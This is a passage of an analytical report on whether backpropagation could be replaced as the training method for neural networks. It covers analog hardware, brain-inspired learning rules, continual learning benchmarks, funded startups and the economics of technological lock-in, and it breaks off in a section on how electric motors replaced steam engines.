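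Running backpropagation on the device is difficult for the same reason. Ulmann and colleagues explain that it usually needs extra circuits, whose own flaws distort the gradient. Calculating each layer's activations and slopes digitally would avoid this but would require converters between every pair of layers.

*Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021) describes physics-aware training in detail. This method is a compromise in which the real device does the forward pass and a digital model of it does the backward pass. In the example, the device produces 2.2, so the measured error is 0.2. The digital model still assumes that the second weight is 2, so it calculates a slope of 0.4 for the first weight when the true slope is 0.44. The direction is still right, so repeated steps bring the real output down to 2. Momeni and colleagues report that this works for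 optical, mechanical and electronic systems, including a network with 10,000 parameters. The method fails when the digital model is too inaccurate for its gradients to point in roughly the right direction.

Training a device that nobody can model even roughly would need a learning rule that relies only on the device's behaviour. Equilibrium propagation is one candidate, and researchers have built small resistor networks that learn with a closely related rule. Momeni and colleagues also describe a method related to Forward-Forward that trained acoustic, microwave and optical systems.

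Random perturbation requires even less knowledge of the device, but changing the weights for every trial wears out some kinds of memory. *Event-triggered Implicit Perturbation for Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of Spiking Transformers* (Lei, Katti and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit design that avoids this wear by adding the perturbation's effect to the layer's output instead of changing the stored weights, much as EGGROLL does in software. A spiking transformer fine-tuned this way reached 76.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is low for that dataset.

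Momeni and colleagues write that an ideal method for training physical networks would need no model of the device, would make training itself faster and cheaper, and would cope with noise, drift and differences between copies of the device. They found that no known method fully meets even one of these conditions. In the version published in *Nature* in 2025, they still conclude that no method for physical networks has matched backpropagation on large models, though they expect this to change.

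### Mortal computation

If a network learns to use the quirks of one device, its weights may be useless on another. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because what the network has learned dies with its hardware. Wright and colleagues quote his view that mortal computation "may be the only option" for running a trillion-weight network on a few watts. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that large efficiency gains come from using the hardware's natural physics directly, and that these physics vary from one device to the next.

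Being unable to copy a trained model easily is a very serious drawback for language models. Developers can train a digital model once and copy it to as many machines as they like. They can also speed up training by having thousands of identical copies learn from different examples and pool their gradients. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) favours mortal computation but accepts that it gives up easy copying. A device that had to learn from 10 trillion tokens by itself, at 10,000 tokens a second, would need more than 30 years. It could instead learn by imitating an existing model, which might take much less data, but every new device would have to repeat this.

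Developers can avoid most of this cost by training on ordinary chips and transferring the result. Wright and colleagues propose building trained models permanently into analog hardware and correcting the remaining errors with small digital networks or a small share of adjustable weights. If every copy of the device had the same errors, developers would need to work out the correction only once. Otherwise each device would need its own short period of training, possibly with a rule that uses only forward passes. Even then, most of the training would use backpropagation, so this would not count as displacement.

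Ulmann and colleagues say that running a model can account for more than 90% of its total energy use and cost. Developers could therefore get most of the savings from analog hardware by running models on it, even if they train them on other hardware.

Digital hardware is becoming more efficient as well. The start-up Taalas has built a digital chip with one language model, Llama 3.1 8B, permanently wired in. Wright and colleagues estimate that it runs the model about ten times as fast as a graphics chip, using about a tenth of the power. Developers can't change the chip's weights, but they can still make identical copies of it. Momeni and colleagues think physical networks would have to be thousands or even millions of times as efficient as digital ones to succeed commercially, given this progress and the existing investment in digital systems.

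Hardware is most likely to force a change if developers want networks too large to simulate digitally. Wright and colleagues expect digital simulation to become too expensive somewhere between a trillion and a million trillion weights, and the lower end of that range is about the size of today's leading models. They suggest building many smaller fixed devices and training only a digital system that coordinates them, or using existing devices to estimate the gradients for larger ones. They also suggest hardware whose weights change through its own physics. This would be a real departure from backpropagation, but it would first need a learning rule that works at that scale.

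## Do the limits of current systems call for a new way of learning?

New hardware might force developers to give up backpropagation. Another argument for a change starts from what today's models do badly. The researchers who make it usually point to the brain, and their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The brain learns from much less data than AI systems, keeps learning throughout life and runs on little power.
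2. The brain does not use backpropagation.
3. The brain's learning rule explains its advantages.
4. So a better rule than backpropagation exists, and researchers can find it.

The brain's advantages over AI systems are mostly real, but the argument that they come from its learning rule is weak, because brains differ from AI systems in many other ways.

### How big the gap is

*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, compares how much practice people and AI systems need to drive. Its author learned in about 50 hours, while Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the author would have driven 1,500 miles, so Waymo's real mileage is over 100,000 times as large. The comparison is a bit unfair, since a new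 driver has already spent years learning to see and move, and Waymo has to handle rare situations that a new driver may not meet for a long time.

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told the outlet that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, such as recognising faces. On that view, the gap would be smaller or absent for a task like predicting how a protein folds.

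The difference in power use is less disputed. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) puts the brain's consumption at roughly 20 watts. Over 20 years that comes to about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, which a single 700-watt data-centre chip uses in seven months. People also keep learning as they work, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed once its developer releases it.

### Whether the brain uses backpropagation

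A sceptical 1989 article by Francis Crick helped persuade many neuroscientists that backpropagation was incompatible with biology. *Brains and backprop*, a forum post from early 2018, lists four common objections and Hinton's replies to them.

One objection is that nobody gives the brain correct answers for most of what it learns. Hinton replies that a network can make its own targets by predicting its input, which is how language models now learn in pretraining. Another objection is that brain cells send all-or-nothing pulses. He replies that the average rate of random pulses can represent a number.

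The other two objections are harder to answer. The first is that backpropagation seems to need each cell to signal both its activity and its error. Hinton suggests that the rate of change of a cell's activity could carry the error. Against this, the post mentions patients with brain damage who can tell that a car has changed position but cannot see it moving, which suggests that separate cells signal change. The last objection is the weight transport problem. Hinton relied on the finding that fixed random feedback can train a network, but later work showed that this method fails on ImageNet. Feedback connections that learn, as in the weight mirror, are a better answer.

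*This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) develops the idea about rates of change into a full theory of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In this theory, about five times a second, the cortex predicts what will happen next and then receives the actual outcome. Both signals pass through the same cells in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Many weak connections from higher areas of the cortex produce the prediction. A few very strong connections from lower areas then fire in a burst and impose the outcome.

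Connections in the cortex run both ways, so the outcome also affects the cells that helped make the prediction. Suppose a cell's activity is 0.5 during the prediction, and feedback from a stronger outcome than predicted then raises it to 0.6. The rise of 0.1 is the cell's error signal, and the connections that were exciting the cell should get stronger. No separate cells have to carry the error. Equilibrium propagation works in much the same way, by comparing two states of one network.

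Each connection then has to detect whether activity is rising or falling. O'Reilly proposes that two competing enzymes do this. Both respond to the same calcium signal, but one strengthens the connection and the other weakens it. If the strengthening enzyme reacts faster, the connection gets stronger when activity rises and weaker when activity falls.

Jang and colleagues tested the prediction in 2026 on pairs of connected brain cells in a laboratory preparation. They drove both cells at 25 or 50 pulses a second for a tenth of a second, then at the same or the other rate for another tenth, and repeated each pattern ten times. The connection strengthened when the rate rose, weakened when it fell, and did not change when it stayed the same. Under a simple Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together, the connection would have strengthened most at a steady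 50 pulses a second.

This is good evidence against the simple Hebbian rule, but much weaker evidence that the cortex approximates backpropagation. The experimenters controlled both cells directly, so the result doesn't establish that natural changes in activity carry errors from distant parts of the brain. In a rival account, predictive coding, separate cells represent the errors. *Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex* (2025) describes how researchers have mapped predictive coding onto the circuits of the cortex. O'Reilly objects that there is no significant evidence for the strict separation of cells that this account needs.

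O'Reilly also argues that the brain must approximate backpropagation because nothing else is known to scale to human-level intelligence. That may be a reasonable inference from AI to the brain, but its conclusion is not independent evidence for backpropagation.

The brain almost certainly doesn't run backpropagation exactly as a computer does, but whether it follows something close to the gradient is an open question. One reader of *Brains and backprop* pointed out that this is the question that matters here. If the brain estimates the same gradient by other means, its learning rule probably isn't the source of its advantages.

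### What evolution could have built

A brain that learned without gradients would be evidence for a better rule than backpropagation only if evolution could have produced backpropagation and settled on something else. *Brains and backprop* makes this point by comparison with wheels. Animals' lack of wheels is no reason to think legs are better on a road, because evolution had no plausible way to produce a wheel that turns freely on an axle.

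This is a problem for some critics of backpropagation. In its September 2026 announcement of its Frontier Intelligence Group, Sakana AI calls backpropagation "biologically impossible". If that is true, evolution could not have produced it, and the brain's learning rule may just be the best one available to living cells. The brain would still prove that another rule can produce human intelligence, but not that this rule is better than backpropagation on a computer.

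### What else could explain the difference

People may generalise differently from language models partly because the brain has so many connections relative to its experience. It has about a hundred trillion, roughly a hundred times the number of weights in a leading model. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so has about 100,000 connections for every second of experience, whereas developers train language models on many tokens for every weight. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, speculates that networks much too large for their data would generalise more like people if developers trained them with unusually large steps. This would change the network's size and training schedule, but it would still use backpropagation.

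Evolution also gives the brain a head start. Babies minutes old prefer looking at blobs arranged like a face. A reader of *Brains and backprop* added that children hear too little speech to work out a language from nothing, so they must rely heavily on inborn structure.

The brain also has several learning systems. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of cells that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly. New memories therefore do less damage to old ones. O'Reilly describes a separate learning rule in the hippocampus, by which a strong signal can change connections that were active several seconds earlier. An AI system that copied this division could still use backpropagation in its slow part or in both parts.

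Another possible limit is the data. A language model learns mostly from text that other people wrote, whereas a child chooses what to look at and finds out what happens when something is pushed off a table. The quality of the data matters a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined each year's public data with each year's public model design, from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on every combination. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The tests were fairly easy, and the split might be different for larger models. Still, developers made all of this progress without replacing backpropagation.

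The learning rule explains even less of the gap in power use, because dropping the backward pass would save too little arithmetic to account for it. Most of the brain's energy savings probably come from its hardware, which keeps memory and computation in the same place.

The best way to isolate the effect of the learning rule is to change only the rule and keep the network and data the same. Researchers have done this with feedback alignment, predictive coding and Forward-Forward, and none of these rules has clearly learned more from the same data than well-tuned backpropagation. These rules may be poor copies of what the brain does, so the tests don't rule out a better biological rule. But the tests are the most direct evidence available, and they count against the argument from the brain.

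### Can current systems keep learning?

When developers train a finished network on something new, it tends to lose what it learned before. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen even in a single unit. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each with a weight of 1, so that two inputs of 1 give an output of 2. Training it on a new example, in which the first input is 1, the second is 0 and the output should be 0, lowers the first weight to 0. The old example then gives 1 instead of 2.

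Weights of 0 and 2 would have satisfied both examples, and alternating between them during training would have found those weights. The unit forgot because it was then trained only on the new example, not because of how it calculated the slope. Feedback alignment and predictive coding would make the same weight changes in a network this small. A new learning rule therefore needs some extra way to protect old knowledge, and developers could often add the same protection to backpropagation.

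They can also avoid the problem by learning without changing the weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) distinguishes learning that changes a model's weights from learning that changes what the system around the model stores, such as notes, past cases and reusable procedures. The second kind doesn't need a rule for changing weights.

So far it works only moderately well. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave AI systems series of related problems with hidden patterns to discover. In one series, an agent answered 40 questions about a database with confusing labels, which changed halfway through. They measured the benefit of experience as

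gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.4 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of 1, has a gain of 25%. The best system, which reached 25.4%, simply kept the whole history in its input. It did better than systems with special memory tools, which often retained outdated or incorrect information. Asawa and colleagues did not test methods that update the weights.

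*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October, tested agents on 120 professional tasks, each with five levels, and agents had to pass one level to unlock the next. The best system, which ran on Claude Opus 5 with fixed weights, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. The scores depend on general skill as well as learning, because one failure locks all the later levels. Developers have since released stronger models, so both sets of results probably understate what is possible now.

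Methods that do change the weights have improved too. In self-distillation, one model is both teacher and student. The teacher gets extra information, such as the correct answer or an error message, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that this taught a model a new programming task with a better balance between learning and forgetting than GRPO did. But *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) found that one of the leading versions was strong at specialising a model but fragile when the model had to learn one thing after another. Claims that such methods allow almost seamless continual learning, which *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes, therefore look premature.

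Google's Titans and Nested Learning designs let part of a network update its weights while the network is in use. The largest Nested Learning model in early 2026 had only 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

Rich Sutton is more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop. This method adds a small step to ordinary backpropagation, regularly resetting a few of the network's least useful units so that the network can keep learning.

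The limit has therefore eased but not disappeared. The main fixes either leave the weights unchanged or update them using gradients from backpropagation. Exceptions, such as the update in *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation*, which uses no backward pass, are still small experiments.

### Who is betting on alternatives

Investors have put a lot of money into companies that expect today's language models to reach a limit. Most of these companies want to change something other than the learning rule. The sum for Flourish comes from Tech Times and the others from Transformer:

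| Company | Money raised | Main change | Would it replace backpropagation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | over $1 billion | Training objective | No |
| World Labs | $1 billion | Training objective and data | No |
| Ineffable Intelligence | over $1 billion | Trial and error instead of human data | Probably not |
| Odyssey | $310 million | Training objective and data | No |
| Unreasonable Labs | $13.5 million | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning | No |
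| Flourish | $500 million | The brain's "core algorithm" | Possibly |

Yann LeCun doesn't think that scaling language models will lead to human-level AI. Through his company, AMI Labs, he wants to build world models, which predict how a situation will change and what effect an action will have. His design, JEPA, converts its input into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary, so it doesn't have to predict every pixel. The network is still trained to reduce an error using backpropagation. World Labs and Odyssey also build world models, using large neural networks that generate video or interactive scenes.

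Ineffable Intelligence is the company of David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero and wants AI to learn from its own experience without imitating people. That would change most of what a model learns from. But AlphaZero, like AlphaGo Zero before it, learned by backpropagation, and Silver criticizes the reliance on human data.

Flourish is the largest project that might lead to a new learning rule. It maps brain cells and their connections to find out how the brain computes, and aims for a system that runs on 20 to 50 watts. According to Tech Times, Flourish has not yet shown a working system that meets this goal. Its researchers might also find that the brain's efficiency comes from its wiring, which engineers could copy while keeping backpropagation.

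Some smaller efforts have no comparable funding figure. Pathway says it is building architectures to follow the transformer. In *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, says that transformers are naturally ill-suited to learning from experience. Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, works on continual learning with relatives of backpropagation. Sakana AI has projects in several categories. One gives artificial neurons a richer structure, another makes transformers sparser, and a third is a form of predictive coding that can train networks of up to 1,000 layers. Only the third would replace backpropagation. Its depth is impressive because predictive coding has struggled with deep networks, but good results on language would still have to be shown separately. Q Labs, which uses random perturbations, is unusual in that its central aim is to replace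 backpropagation.

The five companies in the table that would probably keep backpropagation have raised more than $3.3 billion in total, over six times as much as Flourish. This split shows that even people who bet against language models mostly expect to keep backpropagation. But funding is a poor guide to which idea is right. Alexandre LeBrun, who runs AMI Labs, predicted that every company would soon call itself a world model company to raise money.

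### The case for changing nothing yet

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks that continual learning distracts researchers, and that developers who keep scaling will get "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". The continual learning tests don't support that claim yet. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that developers don't need human-like learning if a model without it can still do most of what they want.

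Dwarkesh Patel had long argued that poor learning was a major obstacle, but later changed position. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, noted that AI companies were paying for training environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or Excel. This would make little sense if a model that learned like a person were close. Eleven months later, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, partly because AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 88 hours. However, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion published later that month, Patel still described models as less useful at work because they lack basic learning abilities.

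Leading developers think they may need new ideas. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sees about a 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing for human-level AI. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures. Neither is evidence for a new learning rule in particular, since a missing idea could just as well concern memory, planning or data.

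A limit of current systems would force a change of learning rule only if another rule could overcome it and more computation, better data and new architectures could not. This may be most likely to happen with robots that have to learn from a few hours of their own experience, because they can't draw on trillions of words that people have already written. Even there, a new rule would have to beat backpropagation combined with a good memory system, and nobody has yet run that comparison at scale.

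## Why a better method might not be adopted

Even if a new learning rule beat backpropagation in a fair comparison, developers might keep using backpropagation because they have spent years fitting their chips, software and skills to it. Economists call this lock-in, where a technology persists because earlier adoption has made it hard to abandon. The theory is sound, but economists dispute its most famous example, and lock-in hinders some rivals to backpropagation much more than others.

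### How an early lead can decide the outcome

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled two technologies that both improve as more people adopt them, for instance because engineers learn from experience. Users arrive one at a time, and each picks whichever technology pays more at that moment. Half of them have a natural preference for A and half for B. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives payoffs that follow this pattern:

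| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who prefer A | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adoption of A | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier adoption of B |
| Users who prefer B | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier adoption of A | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adoption of B |

At first everyone chooses their favourite. Suppose that, by chance, 45 of the first 65 users prefer A. The next user prefers B but chooses A, because A would give them 8 + 4.5 = 12.5 and B only 10 + 2 = 12. This widens A's lead, so everyone who arrives later also chooses A. Once a method leads by more than 20 users, everyone chooses it whatever they prefer, because each adoption adds 0.1 and a user's preference is worth 2.

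Until then, the lead moves up or down by one with each user, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* refers to this problem, known as gambler's ruin, for the mathematics. If the lead has to reach 21, the market tips after 441 users on average, and each technology is equally likely to win. If A happens to get seven ahead early on, its chance of winning rises to two in three.

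Neither technology is better overall in this example, so nobody loses much. In another version of the model, the market settles on the worse one. Each user gets 10 from A plus 0.1 for each earlier adoption of A, or 4 from B plus 0.3 for each earlier adoption of B. The first user chooses A, and so does every later user. After 90 adoptions, A gives the next user 19, but B would have given 31 if the same 90 people had chosen it. The next person to try B would get only 4, so a subsidy of 5 or 10 would not be enough to make them switch. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the work, makes the general point that small subsidies fail once a market has settled on one technology.

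Arthur's result depends on users who each make one choice and look only at past adoptions. A single buyer making all the choices would accept B's early losses for its later gains, and would start with B if it planned more than 61 adoptions. Even after 90 adoptions of A, it would switch if it planned more than 151 further ones. The model also assumes that B has no owner who could sell it cheaply at first to get it started. If the improvements eventually level off, both technologies can survive.

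### The keyboard dispute

The best-known case of alleged lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to a mechanical fault in the typewriter that Christopher Sholes began developing in the 1860s. The metal arms carrying the letters jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce jamming. By the 1890s other designs had removed the problem, and some typewriters had a more sensible layout, but the industry was settling on QWERTY.

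David attributed QWERTY's persistence to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which typists first learned on QWERTY machines. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew them, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Changing a typewriter's keys was becoming cheap while retraining a typist was not, so manufacturers changed their machines to suit the typists. David thought this kind of lock-in requires parts that must fit together, costs that fall as more people use the same system, and investments that are hard to reverse. He called QWERTY "the wrong system" and cited US Navy experiments in which switching to the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

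*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. *Typing Errors* (1996), their later article in Reason, describes the flaws in the Navy report. Typists who retrained on Dvorak got 75% faster, compared with 28% for a group who retrained on QWERTY. But the Navy calculated the two groups' speeds differently, which by itself cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard, was the Navy's top expert on such studies and reportedly ran this one. In a more careful government test in the 1950s, ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speeds on Dvorak. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who practised on QWERTY.

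This evidence weakens the claim that the market made a costly mistake, but not David's account of how QWERTY won. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed the role of independent typing schools. The disagreement about quality is fairly small. Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies that give Dvorak an advantage of 2% to 6% at most, and the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%. *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) goes further and finds that the national variants of the layout were highly efficient for their users' needs. Chance may well have helped QWERTY win, but retraining everyone on Dvorak probably wouldn't be worth it.

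Like supporters of the Dvorak keyboard, anyone who thinks backpropagation is still used only because of lock-in needs to show that an alternative wins a fair test, preferably one not run by the alternative's inventors. Dust hasn't yet passed such a test.

### When staying put is efficient

A technology can last because it is still the best one available, or because switching would cost more than it would gain. Many railway engineers, for example, consider the standard track gauge too narrow but don't think converting the tracks and trains would be worth the expense. Keeping the existing technology is efficient in both cases, even if in the second people would choose differently if they were starting over.

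Keeping an old technology is wasteful when switching would be worth the full cost but people still don't switch, usually because nobody can do it alone. Britain's coal wagons are a better example than QWERTY. In the early twentieth century, British railways carried coal in small, outdated wagons, many of which belonged to the mines. According to research that Puffert cites, larger modern wagons would have saved about 56% of railway operating costs. But a railway would have saved little until most of the wagons had been replaced, and regulations required it to either carry the old ones or compensate their owners. The small wagons remained until the government nationalised both the railways and the mines after the Second World War.

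Liebowitz and Margolis count only avoidable waste as a market failure and doubt that it happens often. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, replied that their classification is of limited use for studying history. For forecasting, why a technology persists matters more than whether its persistence is a market failure. If backpropagation dominates because it is the best learning rule, only a better one can displace it, but if switching costs protect it, a fall in those costs might be enough.

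*QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* states that a switch is worthwhile when the present value of the gains exceeds the switching cost. At a discount rate of 10%, saving $100 million a year for five years is worth about $379 million today, so a developer should switch if doing so costs $300 million but not if it costs $500 million.

### What holds backpropagation in place

Deep learning meets all the conditions David described. The leading chips are very fast at multiplying large, dense grids of numbers, which is most of what backpropagation does. Al Mubasher and Awad add that these chips process large batches synchronously and have memory fast enough to make storing activations tolerable. Learning rules that update each connection separately, at irregular times, run less efficiently on these chips.

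Existing software also suits backpropagation. With automatic differentiation, a researcher writes only the forward pass, and the software works out the backward pass. A new learning rule may need its own code for each type of layer, and that code will probably be slow until someone has spent months improving it. Expertise is another investment that is hard to reverse. Researchers know what a failing backpropagation run looks like and what usually fixes it, but another rule could fail in unfamiliar ways.

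Architectures may be the least visible part of the lock-in. Researchers have kept the designs that train well by backpropagation and dropped many that don't. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes how a design that runs efficiently on the available chips attracts benchmarks, better tools and investment, which reinforce its dominance until it looks inevitable. Researchers then tend to test new learning rules on a transformer, which they know works well with backpropagation. Patel and Han measured the gains from better design in models trained by backpropagation. Better data would presumably help any learning rule, but nobody knows how much of the gain from design would carry over to a different one.

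*Backpropagation-Free Continual Learning* (2026), a review sympathetic to the alternatives, calls backpropagation's dominance self-reinforcing but also "earned".

### The hardware lottery

AI researchers usually call this problem the hardware lottery, after the title of Hooker (2020). An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

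Hooker's main example of a method held back by the available hardware and software is deep learning itself. The ordinary processors of the 1980s and 1990s were badly suited to the large multiplications in neural networks, and the popular AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, were made for logical rules. Graphics chips, developed for video games and films, turned out to be better suited to this work. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

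A more recent example is the capsule network, which was meant to help image networks handle rotation and the arrangement of parts. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips and Google's AI chips.

Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Existing experiments partly answer this for some alternatives to backpropagation, because a chip affects how quickly a training step runs but not how much the network learns from it. Direct feedback alignment, for example, performed worse than backpropagation even though Filipovich and colleagues counted operations rather than hours. Slow chips didn't cause Forward-Forward's low accuracy either. The hardware lottery may have discouraged people from improving these rules, but it doesn't explain their results so far.

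### A break-even calculation

Hardware matters a great deal for cost. The chip time that a training run needs is

chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a figure of 21% for steady pretraining on a version of Nvidia's B300 chip with a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second. At that rate, a run of 1.7 × 10²¹ operations takes about 1,000 chip-hours.

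Now imagine a rival that needs only a third of the operations, which is the most that dropping the backward pass could save. If it uses the chips one fifth as well, it takes ⅓ ÷ ⅕ = 1⅔ times as long:

| Method | Operations | Utilisation | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 21% | 1,000 |
| Rival, one fifth the utilisation | 0.57 × 10²¹ | 4.2% | 1,667 |
| Rival at break-even | 0.57 × 10²¹ | 7% | 1,000 |
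| Rival, equal utilisation | 0.57 × 10²¹ | 21% | 333 |

The rival would cost two thirds more than backpropagation despite doing two thirds less arithmetic. To break even, it would need at least a third of backpropagation's utilisation.

A method that needs less arithmetic does not necessarily run faster. *FlashAttention* (2022) computes attention with more operations than the standard method but runs up to 7.6 times as fast, because it moves much less data in and out of memory. Many earlier methods reduced the number of operations without running any faster, and they were not widely adopted. *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025) similarly warns that calculations on paper misjudge energy consumption because they leave out how fully the chip is used and the fixed overhead of starting each task on it.

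The same formula shows that a rival method can need fewer chip-hours even if it does more arithmetic. In the Beam example, backpropagation uses 21% of the chip's peak speed. A method that needed 10% more arithmetic but used 30% of the peak speed would cut the chip-hours by 23%. SOLO's fastest pipelines gained speed in roughly this way, despite the extra work of training their heads.

### Why the lock-in may be weak

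The typists and the wagon owners had no easy way to switch together, but only a handful of companies train the leading AI models. Each controls its own software, staff and choice of chips, so it is closer to the single buyer who accepts early losses from B. It also doesn't need its competitors to switch. A railway with an unusual gauge can't run its trains on its neighbours' tracks, whereas a chatbot works the same for its users whichever learning rule set its weights. If the new rule trained an ordinary transformer, the company could even keep the software that runs the finished model.

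Developers also train new models often, so they have regular chances to switch methods, and they can test a new method on small models first. If a company spends $2 billion a year on computation for training and a new method cuts this by 30%, it saves $600 million a year and would recover even a $1 billion switching cost in 20 months. The company would keep these gains for itself, and it could stay ahead of competitors for a while by keeping the method secret.

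Risk is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost of new software. A learning rule that works with 2 billion weights might fail with a trillion, and a failed run could set a company back by months. Suppose the chance of failure is one in four and the delay would cost $1 billion. The expected loss is then $250 million, which is more than the expected first-year value of a 10% saving ($150 million) but less than that of a 30% saving ($450 million). Companies are therefore likely to consider only large improvements in the learning rule.

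Architectures, optimisers and hardware "have co-evolved" around backpropagation, as Dahal and colleagues write, but several rivals, including Dust, EGGROLL and SOLO, already run on ordinary chips. Dust's main problem is that it needs far more computation than backpropagation, and a different research culture wouldn't change that.

AI is also making the software easier to replace. *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes how AI developed production-grade training software, with versions for Nvidia's H100 chip and Huawei's Ascend chips. If AI can write training software for different chips, it can probably do much of the work for a different learning rule. That would be harder because there is less existing code to learn from, and ForgeTrain doesn't test it, since its software uses an ordinary backward pass. The same AI tools can also speed up backpropagation, which would raise the performance a rival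 method has to beat.

These points suggest that lock-in would delay the adoption of a clearly better training rule for existing chips by a few years at most. If such a rule halved the cost of training a leading model, at least one company would have a strong reason to use it, and its competitors would try to find out how it was done.

### Rivals that need new chips

A rule that needs its own hardware would be much harder to get adopted. One example is predictive coding, which is slow on ordinary chips. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (Oh, 2026) proposes a digital design with a separate physical core for every unit. Clock cycles per update grow with the width of a layer, while connections grow with the square of the width. A layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs has nearly 17 million connections, so the potential saving is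 large. But that saving is relative to a machine that handles connections one at a time, and graphics chips handle many at once. The advantage is also theoretical so far, and a core for every unit would take up a lot of silicon in a large model.

Hooker estimated that developing a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years. An advanced chip probably costs more now, but AI companies can afford it. The delay may matter more, because developers will keep improving backpropagation in the meantime. Companies have also paid for their current chips already, so until those wear out, a new machine can compete only if buying and running it costs no more than running the old ones.

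Chip makers and researchers also face a coordination problem. A chip maker wants evidence that a learning rule works on large models before designing a chip for it, but researchers may need the chip to produce it. For neuromorphic chips, Al Mubasher and Awad cite an assessment that the field also lacks good low-level software and an agreed way to measure performance. One organisation could avoid the coordination problem by paying for both the chip and the research, much as an owner of technology B could subsidise its first users. Flourish has raised enough to develop several chips at the prices Hooker gives, but it would still need to find a learning rule worth building them for.

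## How earlier dominant technologies were replaced

Lock-in can slow a change of technology without preventing it. Six earlier contests between an established technology and a challenger give some idea of how long such changes take. In AI, deep networks replaced hand-designed features, and transformers replaced recurrent networks. In electronics, the transistor replaced the vacuum tube, but gallium arsenide failed to replace silicon. In factories, electric motors replaced steam engines after a long delay. In applied mathematics, two methods for solving the same problems have coexisted for decades. For each case, the main questions are what triggered the change, how large the challenger's advantage was when users switched, how many years passed between the first demonstration and majority use, and what knowledge carried over.

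### Steam engines and electric motors

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the first use of electricity to drive factory machines to about 1883. Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899 and 25% in 1909. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put the share at just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Motors therefore took about 36 years from their first use to make up most of this capacity.

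Electric drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving was at most 0.75% of total cost and was not the main attraction. Wengenroth writes in *How They Won the Market* that where steam was already established, electric motors had a chance only if they could do something that steam could not easily do.

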